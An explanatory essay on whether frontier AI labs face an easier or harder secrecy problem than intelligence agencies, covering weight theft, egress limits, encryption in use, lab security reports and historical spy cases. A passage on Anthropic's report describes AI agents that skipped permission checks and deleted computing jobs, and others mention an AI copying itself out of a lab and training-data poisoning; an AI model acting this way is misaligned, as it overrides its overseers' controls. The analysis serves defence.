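# Do AI Labs Face an Easier or Harder Secrecy Problem Than Intelligence Agencies?

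## What are labs and agencies each trying to keep secret, and from whom?

Intelligence agencies gather information about foreign states and other targets, mostly in secret, and they have to stop those targets from learning what the agencies know and how they know it. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They sell products, but they also hold secrets that foreign governments want, and some of those governments have been stealing secrets from Western agencies for decades. The agencies' record, including their failures, is therefore an obvious guide to what the labs can expect, though how good a guide it is depends first on what each has to protect.

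### The labs' secrets

A trained AI model is stored as a file. The file contains the model weights, a very large set of numbers that were adjusted during training until the model performed well. Situational Awareness' *lock down the labs*, part of an essay series on AI and national security, describes a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server". For the most capable models, the file runs to terabytes.

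Security specialists single out the weights because a thief who has them can use the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, compares the cost of making a frontier model with the cost of running a stolen one. Making one takes data, algorithmic improvements and an enormous amount of computing. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models by now. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only its architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which they may be able to work out from the weights, and enough computing, which RAND put at less than half a cent for roughly 750 words.

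A stolen intelligence report gives its reader information, but someone who steals a model's weights can also put the model to work writing software or searching other people's software for flaws. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls this "immediate, deployable capability", because the thief can run and adapt the model without doing any further research. The developer can no longer refuse dangerous requests to the stolen copy, watch for misuse or withdraw it. The thief still needs chips, and the number available limits how many copies of the model can run.

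Labs have to guard more than model weights. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) listed algorithmic secrets, training datasets and AI hardware as well as the models themselves. Algorithmic secrets, also called algorithmic insights, are knowledge of how to train or run models better, and much of that knowledge is in people's heads. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard written with security staff from the labs, adds what goes into a model and what comes out. An attacker who controls the inputs can plant hidden faults, and one who collects enough outputs can train another model on them to give it some of the same abilities, which is called distillation.

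Labs have also begun to hold secret knowledge of unfixed software vulnerabilities, which used to belong mainly to spies and criminals. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that AI companies had a backlog of thousands of newly found vulnerabilities, which their own models had helped to discover. Until someone fixes those flaws, anyone with a list of them could use it to break into other people's computers.

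### The agencies' secrets

An agency's most closely held secrets are usually the identities of its human sources. Sources who are exposed can be imprisoned or killed, and their exposure deters potential recruits. Collection methods, such as a tapped cable or a broken cipher, rank next. They stop working once the target learns of them and changes its habits. An agency also holds hacking tools, cryptographic keys and many finished reports. A single report may look harmless, but a careful reader can often work out from its contents which source or method supplied them.

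When an agency's sources, methods or reports leak, the harm comes from what others learn. Hacking tools and cryptographic keys are the closest thing an agency has to model weights, because whoever steals them can use them. But no fix can disable a stolen model, although a software maker can fix the flaw that a stolen tool exploits and an agency can replace a stolen key.

Agencies protect all this with four practices that recur throughout any comparison with the labs.

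Classification is the formal marking of information by how much harm its disclosure could do. The United States uses three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret), and the marking determines who may read a document, where they may keep it and what penalties they face if they pass it on.

A security clearance is a government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may see classified information. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the standard US investigation can take months or years. Investigators check the applicant's criminal and financial records, may interview friends and family, and sometimes give a polygraph test.

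Compartmentation limits each person, even one with a clearance, to the secrets their task requires. Physical compartmentation uses sealed, guarded facilities where computers have no link to outside networks and few people may enter more than one working area.

Counterintelligence means finding and stopping hostile intelligence operations, including spies on one's own staff. Its hardest target is the insider, a person who misuses authorised access, willingly or under coercion. AI Frontiers reports that after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked a large number of National Security Agency documents in 2013, the agency began to require two-person approval for high-risk tasks and to monitor its staff for unusual behaviour.

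### The attackers

Labs and agencies share their most dangerous adversaries. Lohn traces a series of Chinese operations that began more than twenty years ago with Titan Rain, a campaign against the US government and its defence contractors. The series includes Operation Aurora, which took intellectual property from American technology companies in 2009, and the later theft of the US government's personnel records. AI companies are the newest targets. War on the Rocks (2025), a national security publication, names Russia's intelligence services as a second threat.

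It is less clear how badly these states want the weights. Situational Awareness predicts that AI will become the first priority of every intelligence agency in the world. Lohn sees reasons on both sides. Leading models now give a tactical advantage in hacking, and theft may be the only way for a state to learn what an unreleased model can do. But Lohn also argues that China, unlike the United States, has been competing for wide adoption of cheap and adequate models, and that it blocks American AI services at its border. Both sources are making judgements about intentions, though Lohn's rests on more observed behaviour. These intentions matter because even the richest state can mount only a handful of its most ambitious operations at once, and a lab targeted by one faces a very different secrecy problem.

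Criminal groups, commercial rivals and disgruntled employees rank below states as threats to labs, and agencies face them too. Thiergart and colleagues add an AI model that sabotages its developer's research or copies itself out of the lab's systems, a possible attacker with no precedent in the agencies' history.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from RAND's 2024 framework. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security personnel and staff of the frontier labs, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at a model's weights. These range from exploiting outdated software to bribery, extortion, tampering with suppliers' equipment and armed break-ins. Most have real precedents. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if several experts vouched for non-public cases, or if most of the experts who commented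 thought it new but likely.

The framework sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and pairs each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5. The figures below are rough upper bounds for a single operation and come from the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Level that should stop it |
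|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
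| OC4 | 100 people with mixed skills, one year, with state support | $10 million | Standard operations by leading state services | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, with state support | $1 billion | The few operations a leading state ranks highest | SL5 |

An SL3 system can probably stop organised criminals and insiders. An SL4 system can probably stop most standard operations by the leading state services, and RAND notes that the top states can each run more than a hundred of those a year. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. The attacker at this level has up to a hundred times the money of the one below, and can draw on access and infrastructure that a state has built up over decades. It may recruit staff, intercept communications and tamper with hardware at the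 same time against one target.

Each security level demands more of the defender than the last. SL4 includes a hardware-enforced egress limit, which slows exfiltration by capping how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. For SL5, RAND calls for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its Top Secret compartmented information, along with other measures such as eight independent layers of security. A lab would therefore have to do more than match an agency's protections to reach SL5. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024, but Thiergart and colleagues hope to make it an option for labs by 2028 or 2029.

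The scale has two weaknesses. RAND's feasibility estimates describe a single operation, but a defender faces many. An attacker who makes twenty independent attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The experts also agreed far less about the top of the scale than the bottom. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are informed opinion and have not been tested in a way that would settle this disagreement.

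### From agency breaches to labs

The argument that labs will lose their secrets rests on the agencies' record. Agencies have lost secrets despite long experience, legal powers over their staff and the backing of a state, and labs have less of all three.

RAND uses part of this argument when it cites breaches at several US intelligence agencies, at Google and Microsoft, and in Iran's nuclear programme to show that organisations can invest heavily in security and still suffer severe losses. The examples support that claim well, but the conclusion about labs needs a further premise, that a lab's task is at least as hard as an agency's. If protecting a model's weights is about as hard as protecting an agency's files, the labs, which have less experience of keeping secrets, should expect to do worse than the agencies. The agencies' losses prove little about labs if the labs' task is easier, and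 understate the labs' risk if it is harder.

Labs and agencies may face different tasks. An agency's reports are useless unless officials read them, so it must share its secrets with many people. A lab can let its staff and customers use a model without letting them copy the weights, but it has to serve a great many customers.

The public record is also incomplete. Secrets that an agency has kept don't make the news, so a list of known breaches doesn't show what share of secrets was lost. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public either. People outside government therefore can't use this record to calculate a failure rate and apply it to a lab.

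People who make the argument often conflate how hard the task is with how well equipped the defender is. Lohn touches on both in one sentence, describing the AI companies as relative upstarts with little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage, and adding that their business often relies on providing access to their technology at extreme scales. Inexperience concerns the defender's means, while providing access on that scale makes the task itself harder, and would do so even for the most experienced agency.

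The distinction between the difficulty of the task and a lab's means of doing it matters because the remedies differ. A lab can improve its means by hiring experienced people, spending more or getting help from a government. Some means may be out of a company's reach, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private background checks can ever replace a government clearance at SL5. The difficulty of the task changes only when the lab changes what it does, for instance by keeping fewer copies of the weights or selling less access. A lab could have an easier task than an agency and still be more likely to fail at it, because it is so much worse equipped.

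The answer may also vary among a lab's secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a lab might reasonably protect its weights to the fourth level and its algorithmic insights only to the second, if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. The answer depends just as much on the attacker. A lab might find it easier than an agency would to keep its weights from a criminal gang, but harder to keep a new training method from a foreign service that has befriended one of its researchers.

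## Is one large file easier to guard than millions of documents?

For the weights alone, there is a good case that a lab has the easier job. An agency has to protect millions of documents that differ in sensitivity and sit on many systems, while a lab's security team knows exactly which file it has to protect. This was one of RAND's reasons for concentrating on weights, which it thought were hard to secure, but easier than a model's architecture or training data. An engineer can memorize an architecture, but nobody can memorize a trillion numbers.

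Hardly anyone needs a copy of a model's weights, so a lab can put them behind an interface that accepts requests and returns results but has no command for copying. An intelligence agency can't protect its reports this way, because an analyst who reads one can remember it or photograph the screen.

If few people need copies, a lab can in principle keep the weights in a few places and treat a copy anywhere else as a warning sign. In practice, labs have been less strict. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the task force behind the SL5 draft, said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops, though labs would probably move towards keeping them only in data centres. A lab that sells its model also has to put copies wherever it serves customers.

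The file's size helps the lab too, because moving it takes time.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), each stored in 8 bits, takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. Over a connection of 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying the model takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, while copying a 1-megabyte document takes 8 seconds.

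| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 1 megabyte | 0.008 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Model with 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| The same model, compressed about sevenfold | 144 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 13 days |
| Model with 10 trillion parameters, 8 bits each | 10 terabytes | 22 hours | 2.5 years |

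An egress limit, which caps the data leaving a server, protects model weights better than documents because the weights are much larger. A cap of 1 megabit per second would barely slow someone stealing reports, but stealing the weights would take three months. As Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, if only 10 gigabytes can leave a server, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes from it. That holds however the thief got in, even if nobody has noticed. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap built into hardware, so that an intruder who controls the software can't raise it.

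Unless the cap is tight enough to prevent the theft, it only delays it, and how much the delay helps depends on whether anyone is watching. Suppose a lab's security staff have a 5 per cent chance each day of noticing a transfer, independently of other days. A thief who needs 93 days has less than a 1 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed, and one who needs 13 days has about a 51 per cent chance. If the daily chance of detection is only 1 per cent, those chances rise to about 39 and 88 per cent.

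Stopping a theft partway also helps a lab more than it helps an agency. A model missing a third of its weights doesn't work, so a lab that cuts off the transfer on day 60 has lost little of practical use, while an agency that catches a document thief at the same stage has lost two-thirds of the documents.

Compression shortens all these times. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model to about a seventh of its size at 8 bits per parameter with little loss of ability, though a larger model lost much more ability. Compression to a seventh would cut 93 days to 13. Labs also compress their own models to make them cheaper to run. At 4 bits per parameter, the file in the example would already be half the size. Larger models favour the lab, since ten times the parameters take ten times as long to move.

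A lab can't set the cap as low as it likes, however, because it has to send the model's answers to users. Suppose 100 million people each receive 5,000 words a day, at six bytes a word. That makes 3 terabytes of text a day, and a single connection capped at that rate could carry the 1-terabyte file out in 8 hours. If the lab divided the traffic equally among a hundred sites and capped each one separately, a thief at any one site would need 33 days, but the lab would then have a hundred sites to defend. Images, audio and video would require far higher caps than text. Thiergart and colleagues say their cap assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and that a lab needs other controls where it isn't.

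Compressing the answers allows a tighter cap. Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, had a model rewrite its answers more briefly and then encoded them efficiently, which reduced the text to about 3 per cent of its original size. In the example, that would lower the cap from 3 terabytes a day to 90 gigabytes and lengthen the theft from 8 hours to 11 days. They add that weights compress less well than text, so compression should help the defender more than the thief.

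They also tried a more extreme method, in which a small model outside the boundary drafts an answer, sends ten yes-or-no questions about it to a large model inside, and revises the draft using the replies, so only ten bits leave the boundary. Of the problems that the small model had failed and the large model could solve, the small model then solved 23 to 72 per cent on the easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on the harder ones. Much of this improvement didn't come from the large model. On a set of school mathematics problems, the rate was 23 per cent with the large model's answers and 19 per cent when the small model answered its own questions. The method is a long way from replacing ordinary answers, so any lab with a popular product will have to let a fairly large amount of data out for some time.

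### Approval by two people, and encryption in use

If two people must approve direct access to model weights, a spy has to recruit or deceive a second person and a hacker has to take over a second account. The rule works well for weights because these requests should be rare. If a handful of engineers ask in a week, a colleague can check why each one needs access. An agency can apply the same rule to a few dangerous tasks, as the National Security Agency did after Snowden, but it can't require a second approval every time an analyst opens a report.

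The rule is much weaker if the second person approves everything out of habit, or if one administrator can switch the check off. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing the rule with cryptography, so that each person holds only part of what the operation requires. The US government guidance they build on advises organisations to consider rotating the duty, which makes it harder for two people to collude.

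Encryption makes a stolen copy useless to anyone without the key. Encrypting a file on a disk or on its way between computers is routine. But a processor can't calculate with encrypted numbers at any practical speed, so the machine has to decrypt the weights into its working memory to run the model. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the operating system, the program that lets several customers share one server, and the cloud provider's administrative tools can all read the weights there. An attacker who takes over any of these can copy the weights in readable form.

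Encryption in use, also called confidential computing, is meant to close this gap. In the SL5 draft's version, the weights reach the AI accelerator (the specialised chip that runs the model) still encrypted. The accelerator then:

1. shuts the host computer out of the memory it is about to use;
2. decrypts the weights and does the calculation;
3. encrypts whatever it is going to send out;
4. lets the host back in.

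A large model needs many accelerators at once, so the chips also encrypt what they send one another. Each chip's manufacturer builds in a key that lets the lab check that the chip is genuine and running authorised software before sending it any weights. This arrangement suits weights because, unlike a report, they never have to appear on anyone's screen.

Current chips fall short of this design. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the host's main processor, and that commercial chipmakers' security doesn't cover attackers who can physically handle the hardware. Current chips also don't stop an intruder from combining permitted operations to extract data. New hardware features take years to develop, so a lab that wants them has to persuade chipmakers long before it needs them.

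### Anthropic's controls and the SL5 draft

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten controls on its weights, three of which rely on the features that make weights easier to guard. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, to make removing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. A second employee must approve requests for access. Technical rules prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter.

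The other seven would suit any company with valuable data. Employees' devices run only approved software, staff log in with physical security keys, and only approved company devices can connect to systems that hold weights. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Anthropic separates its networks by sensitivity, collects security logs centrally and scans them for anomalies. Its systems block sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even for users with valid credentials.

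Anthropic doesn't publish how fast its egress limit lets data leave, so outsiders can't work out whether a thief would need days or months to copy the file out. Its list of "notable" controls doesn't include encryption of data while it is being processed, though Anthropic may have controls it didn't list.

Anthropic says the controls are meant to stop most attackers without state backing. It excludes state-sponsored programmes that target it specifically, roughly ten other groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders". It defines these insiders broadly, as those who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Requiring a second employee's approval makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it would stop them.

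Anthropic's next edition kept the same ten controls and still excluded state attackers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic removed caveats about six of the controls from the public version without saying which. It also said that no frontier developer could yet protect its weights from the attackers Anthropic excludes. It expects this to become harder because new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, and because each time it closes another way of extracting a model's abilities, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

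Other assessments are consistent with this. In 2025 Thiergart informally placed most frontier labs between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* story from December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. If they are right, the two labs' security is so far only about good enough to stop criminals, even though their secret is fairly easy to guard.

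The SL5 draft would move the weights into "weight enclaves", each confined to a single facility, on a network with no connection to the outside. Only tested and signed code could run in an enclave, and researchers couldn't write and run code there interactively. A hardware cap would limit how much data could pass from an enclave to the rest of the isolated network. A thief who got around the cap would still have to get the weights off that network. Anything too large for the cap would travel on encrypted drives.

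The rooms would follow the US government's rules for facilities that hold its most sensitive intelligence. They would have interlocking doors and shielding against radio emissions, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. At least one of the two people approving an operation on the weights would come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

None of this is settled. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards agency, listed talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3. Thiergart and colleagues haven't specified how tight the cap should be. They don't know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, or whether any long-distance link can be secured against a leading state. If no such link can be secured, labs may be unable to spread one training run across distant sites. The draft is mainly for a lab that uses its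 model internally to automate AI research. Its network has no public-facing systems, so a lab couldn't sell access to a model from inside it.

### One stolen copy is enough

A thief who gets into an agency usually gets only part of what it holds, such as one office's files or the reports on one country. Compartmentation is supposed to keep losses that small. A lab can restrict who reaches the weights, but it can't give each team a harmless fraction of a working model. Anyone who obtains one complete copy has the whole model and can easily duplicate it, and the lab can't recall it.

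An agency with 100 equally valuable compartments, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being robbed, would expect to lose about a tenth of its secrets. It would almost certainly lose something, but would have practically no chance of losing everything. A lab with one file and a 5 per cent risk of theft would have half the expected loss and would probably lose nothing, but a single theft would take everything. Whether the lab is better off depends on how much worse a total loss is than repeated partial ones. If the model could help a thief build weapons or break into other people's computers, the lab could reasonably prefer repeated partial losses to a small risk of total loss.

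Having everything in a single file also affects how attackers behave. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank study, describes the data centres used to train frontier models as having "an unprecedented concentration of value". A foreign intelligence service can concentrate its attack there, just as the lab can concentrate its defences. Stealing all of an agency's secrets might take hundreds of separate operations, and the same people and money could go into one attempt on a lab. Having a single file to guard therefore probably helps most against criminals, who can look for an easier victim. A state that has made the theft a top priority may be willing to spend years on it, so a 93-day transfer would deter it much less.

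The best evidence against relying on a file's size to prevent theft comes from the CIA. In March 2017 WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents, began releasing material about the agency's hacking tools under the name "Vault 7". The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls the theft of this material the largest data loss in the agency's history, and concludes that an employee stole at least 180 gigabytes, and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes, in the spring of 2016. Even the lower figure is larger than the compressed model in the example, and the upper one is 34 times the size of the uncompressed model.

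The high end of that estimate is almost 190 times the low end, because the network the data came from didn't monitor its users and kept poor records of server activity. For the same reason, the CIA didn't discover the theft until WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The task force added that if the thief had given the material to a foreign state and nobody had published it, the agency might still have been unaware of the theft.

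The daily chance of detection in the earlier arithmetic was therefore close to zero, so it made little difference whether a transfer took three hours or three months. The network also had no effective controls on removable media, and an egress limit doesn't stop someone from copying data to a pocket-sized drive that holds a terabyte or more. Users shared administrator passwords and could reach old data indefinitely, and most of the unit's sensitive cyber weapons weren't in separate compartments. The task force blamed the unit for putting building its tools ahead of securing them.

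But part of the Vault 7 case supports the argument that a larger file is harder to steal. The CIA kept the final versions of the tools and their source code in a folder it called Gold, which ran to several terabytes. The task force judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks didn't have the folder. Its reasons were that WikiLeaks had been publishing older material even though Gold held newer and more easily used versions, that the folder was better protected, and that its size made it harder to export. Because the task force was inferring what a thief failed to take, this is weaker evidence than the theft itself. The task force also cited protection and size together, and the CIA had no way to separate their effects.

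A lab with working egress limits, central logs and a second approver is better protected than the CIA's hacking unit was in 2016. But these controls protect only what they cover, and labs have gaps too. According to ai.rud.is's account of Anthropic's August report, an employee whose AI use the company wasn't monitoring gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others, which skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Nothing suggests that weights were at risk, and Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents. But its monitoring had missed activity on a sensitive system, and staff could not have discovered a quiet copy the same way, because copying would not have removed any jobs.

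### The nearest thing a state has to model weights

Among the state secrets that a thief can use immediately, a cryptographic key is the most like a model's weights. Each is a single object made of numbers, and people can benefit from it without reading it. States have guarded keys for far longer than anyone has guarded weights.

The main difference is size. A modern key may be only 256 bits long. It would cross a 1-megabit connection in about a quarter of a millisecond, and a person could copy it onto a scrap of paper, so an egress limit doesn't help. But a key is small enough to fit inside a tamper-resistant chip. The chip does the encrypting and decrypting and has no function for releasing the key, so an intruder who controls the rest of the computer can at most make the chip use it. The SL5 draft requires each accelerator to store the keys it uses for encrypted data in a separate secure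 component that the host computer can't reach. Encryption in use is meant to protect the weights in a similar way, but a model fills the memory of many chips, which gives an attacker many more places to try.

Encrypting the weights also gives the lab a second secret to keep, the decryption key. The SL5 draft would have labs carry encrypted drives between enclaves. An attacker who stole one would have the whole model and need only the key to read it, without spending months copying the weights. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want two people to approve operations on the keys as well as on the weights.

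Even experienced states have lost keys, most famously through the Walker spy ring. John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s and continued until his arrest in 1985. The most valuable things he sold were key lists, the printed settings that operators used to set up their cipher machines each day. The machines' designers had assumed that an enemy might capture one, as North Korea did when it seized the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968, so a captured machine couldn't decrypt the Navy's messages without that day's key.

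But the keys had to reach ships and bases around the world, and they went on paper. Walker handled them as part of his job. He photographed the lists and passed the film to his Soviet contacts. After leaving the Navy, he kept supplying them through Jerry Whitworth, a friend who was still serving. The FBI caught Walker after his former wife reported him.

In one respect Walker had a harder task than someone stealing a model's weights. A key list covered particular communications for a limited period, so the ring had to keep delivering new ones for more than seventeen years, and every delivery was another chance to be caught. The weight thief has to succeed only once, although the stolen model will gradually fall behind newer ones.

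Walker also depended on the Navy giving people keys they could read. He could not have photographed a key that never left its chip. A lab could come close to protecting its weights this way if they were readable only inside accelerators and nobody could order an unencrypted copy to be made. A researcher who keeps the weights on a laptop, or an engineer who can load them onto an unprotected server to track down a fault, is in much the same position as a Navy radioman with a key list.

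## What must stay secret besides the weights, and for how long?

Besides the weights, a lab has to protect its knowledge of how it made the model. That knowledge is spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories, much as an agency's secrets are. The lab also has to protect unpublished research results, and plans that rivals and foreign governments would like to see. Most of these secrets are small and many people need them for their work, so controls designed for a terabyte of weights do little to protect them.

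### Why training methods don't stay in one place

RAND's second study of AI security, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, covers algorithmic insights. Some, such as the transformer, the network design behind most modern language models, improve training itself. Others improve a model after its main training, for example by using people's ratings to teach it to follow instructions. Still others make a finished model cheaper to run.

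How hard an insight is to protect depends on how complicated it is, how many employees need it, where they record it, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. A training recipe can exist in code, in an internal document and in its developers' heads, and a thief can go after whichever is easiest to reach. Labs can centralise some of this information, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think isolating insights completely may be infeasible.

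They also found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. Someone could pass on certain insights in a 30-minute call. At 150 words a minute, that is 4,500 words, or about 27 kilobytes of text. Under an egress limit of 1 megabit per second, the text would take about a fifth of a second to send, while a 1-terabyte model would take 93 days. But an end-to-end training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much for anyone to recite from memory.

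Stolen methods can make up for a shortage of chips. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs about eight times as much computing to match the leader, and one who is three months behind needs about 30 per cent more. But the trend doesn't show how much computing any one lab's secrets would save, because it covers the whole field, including methods that researchers published openly, and the evidence for it stops in 2023.

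Unlike stolen weights, a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to train a model. But a thief who has those can use the method in every model they train afterwards. For a well-equipped state, some methods could therefore be worth more than any single model.

### Forty-four ways to steal an insight

The 38 attack vectors in RAND's 2024 study of model weights also apply to insights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six more. An attacker can watch or listen from outside a building, plant a device inside it, read a screen over someone's shoulder, draw an employee into talking about work, or get the information from a former employee. A more exotic method is to poison a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to somewhere less secure.

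Apart from the poisoning, these are old espionage techniques, and they work because an insight can be short enough to write on a whiteboard or mention in a conversation. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which the Americans didn't find until 1952. A device like that would be nearly useless for stealing weights, but it could pick up a discussion of why a training run had failed.

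The study drew on 20 experts, who consistently ranked human intelligence, the recruitment or manipulation of people, as their top concern. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit several weaknesses, including exposed passwords and careless former employees. Three specialised in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research, so the group was probably better at judging how a spy would work than how much the defences would hinder researchers.

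The study applies RAND's scale of security levels to the defence of insights. Compartmentation provides most of the protection from SL2 upwards. The last column of the table follows the study's example of a researcher who chooses training data and wants to know about another team's valuable training recipe.

| Level | Some of what it adds for insights | What the researcher gets |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Intrusion detection on important devices; private AI systems for internal tests | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
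| SL2 | Encrypted devices; access by job role; security training; exit procedures for leavers | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
| SL3 | Formal compartments with their own codewords and nondisclosure agreements; no personal devices or removable drives; monitoring for unusual behaviour | A summary that leaves out the techniques, sent through a channel that logs it and raises an alert |
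| SL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; networks with no outside connection; no externally hosted AI coding assistants; travel rules; a duty to report relationships | The same kind of summary, after two people approve it, with a hidden mark that identifies her copy |
| SL5 | Vetted staff who each work in one top compartment; no remote work; facilities built to the government's standard for its most sensitive intelligence; possibly living quarters on site | The summary arrives on a controlled drive, and she never learns who wrote it |

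The first two levels are ordinary good practice, and security-conscious defence contractors already do much of what SL3 requires. SL4 and SL5 would change how a lab works. Most experts with an intelligence background thought shielded and soundproofed rooms were essential for defending against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Few disputed that the strictest measures would slow research.

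Protecting insights slows research more than protecting weights does. A lab can lock up the weights and still let researchers use the model, but restricting insights means restricting what researchers may say to one another. Intelligence agencies accept such restrictions, even though an analyst may never see the report that would explain a puzzle. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so it is hard for a lab to compartmentalize information without keeping some of it from people whose projects need it.

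### OpenAI's shared repository

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story from November, shows how far this knowledge can spread inside a lab. According to five people familiar with its practices, OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for storing code, and Slack, a workplace chat service. Some employees had complained to managers about the company's security for years.

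OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said that the shared repository doesn't contain all its code, the weights or other critical details of its models. One of the five people also said that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

Both accounts could be true. OpenAI could restrict access to its weights and most secret projects and still leave plenty of useful methods where any programmer could read them. Outsiders can't tell how much is in the shared repository, but if the five people are right, the projects there had less protection than SL2's need-to-know rule would give them.

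Companies choose a single repository because it makes working across projects easier. But GitHub sets read permissions for a whole repository, not for individual folders, as Plumb (2026) explains in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*. An intruder who takes over an account with access can therefore read the whole repository. In July 2026, outside security researchers took over an OpenAI employee's account and reached the company's shared repository less than 72 hours after finding the first flaw. They submitted one harmless change to prove they had access and stopped before reading any code.

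The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, because an intruder had to work out which parts mattered. AI agents can now do that work. A security adviser whom Plumb interviewed said that coding agents navigate a large codebase much faster than a human attacker. AI tools can also search documents. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, the engineer had used a staff AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

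An internal AI tool can also reveal one team's secrets to another without any intruder, if it can read files that its user isn't allowed to see. Agencies that give their analysts AI tools to search their archives will face the same problem. Labs will probably face it sooner and more often, because their researchers use coding agents all day.

### What Klaus Fuchs took from Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, tried to keep a new technology secret while thousands of people developed it. Its bomb laboratory, Los Alamos, stood on a remote mesa in New Mexico behind fences and guards, and censors read the residents' mail. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each person to know only what their job required. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, thought its scientists would solve their problems faster if they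 could discuss one another's work, and he persuaded Groves to let them.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, was one of those scientists. He had been passing secrets to Soviet intelligence since 1941, when he joined the British bomb programme. At Los Alamos he worked on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. In February 1945, while visiting his sister in Massachusetts, he gave a Soviet courier several handwritten pages about the bomb. In June he gave the same courier a fuller description in Santa Fe, with a sketch and dimensions.

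Fuchs also explained why a simpler design, which fired one piece of nuclear material into another, wouldn't work with plutonium. Knowing what fails can save a rival a great deal of time, and in AI research it can also save an enormous amount of computing.

The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The country still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, just as someone with a stolen training recipe still needs chips and data.

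The fences and guards at Los Alamos could have stopped someone from carrying out a crate of documents, but Fuchs understood the design and could write it down elsewhere. An egress limit likewise can't stop employees from leaving with what they know. Controls on files would still have made the description the Soviets received less exact, because by his own later account Fuchs checked the figures in his June report against the laboratory's papers.

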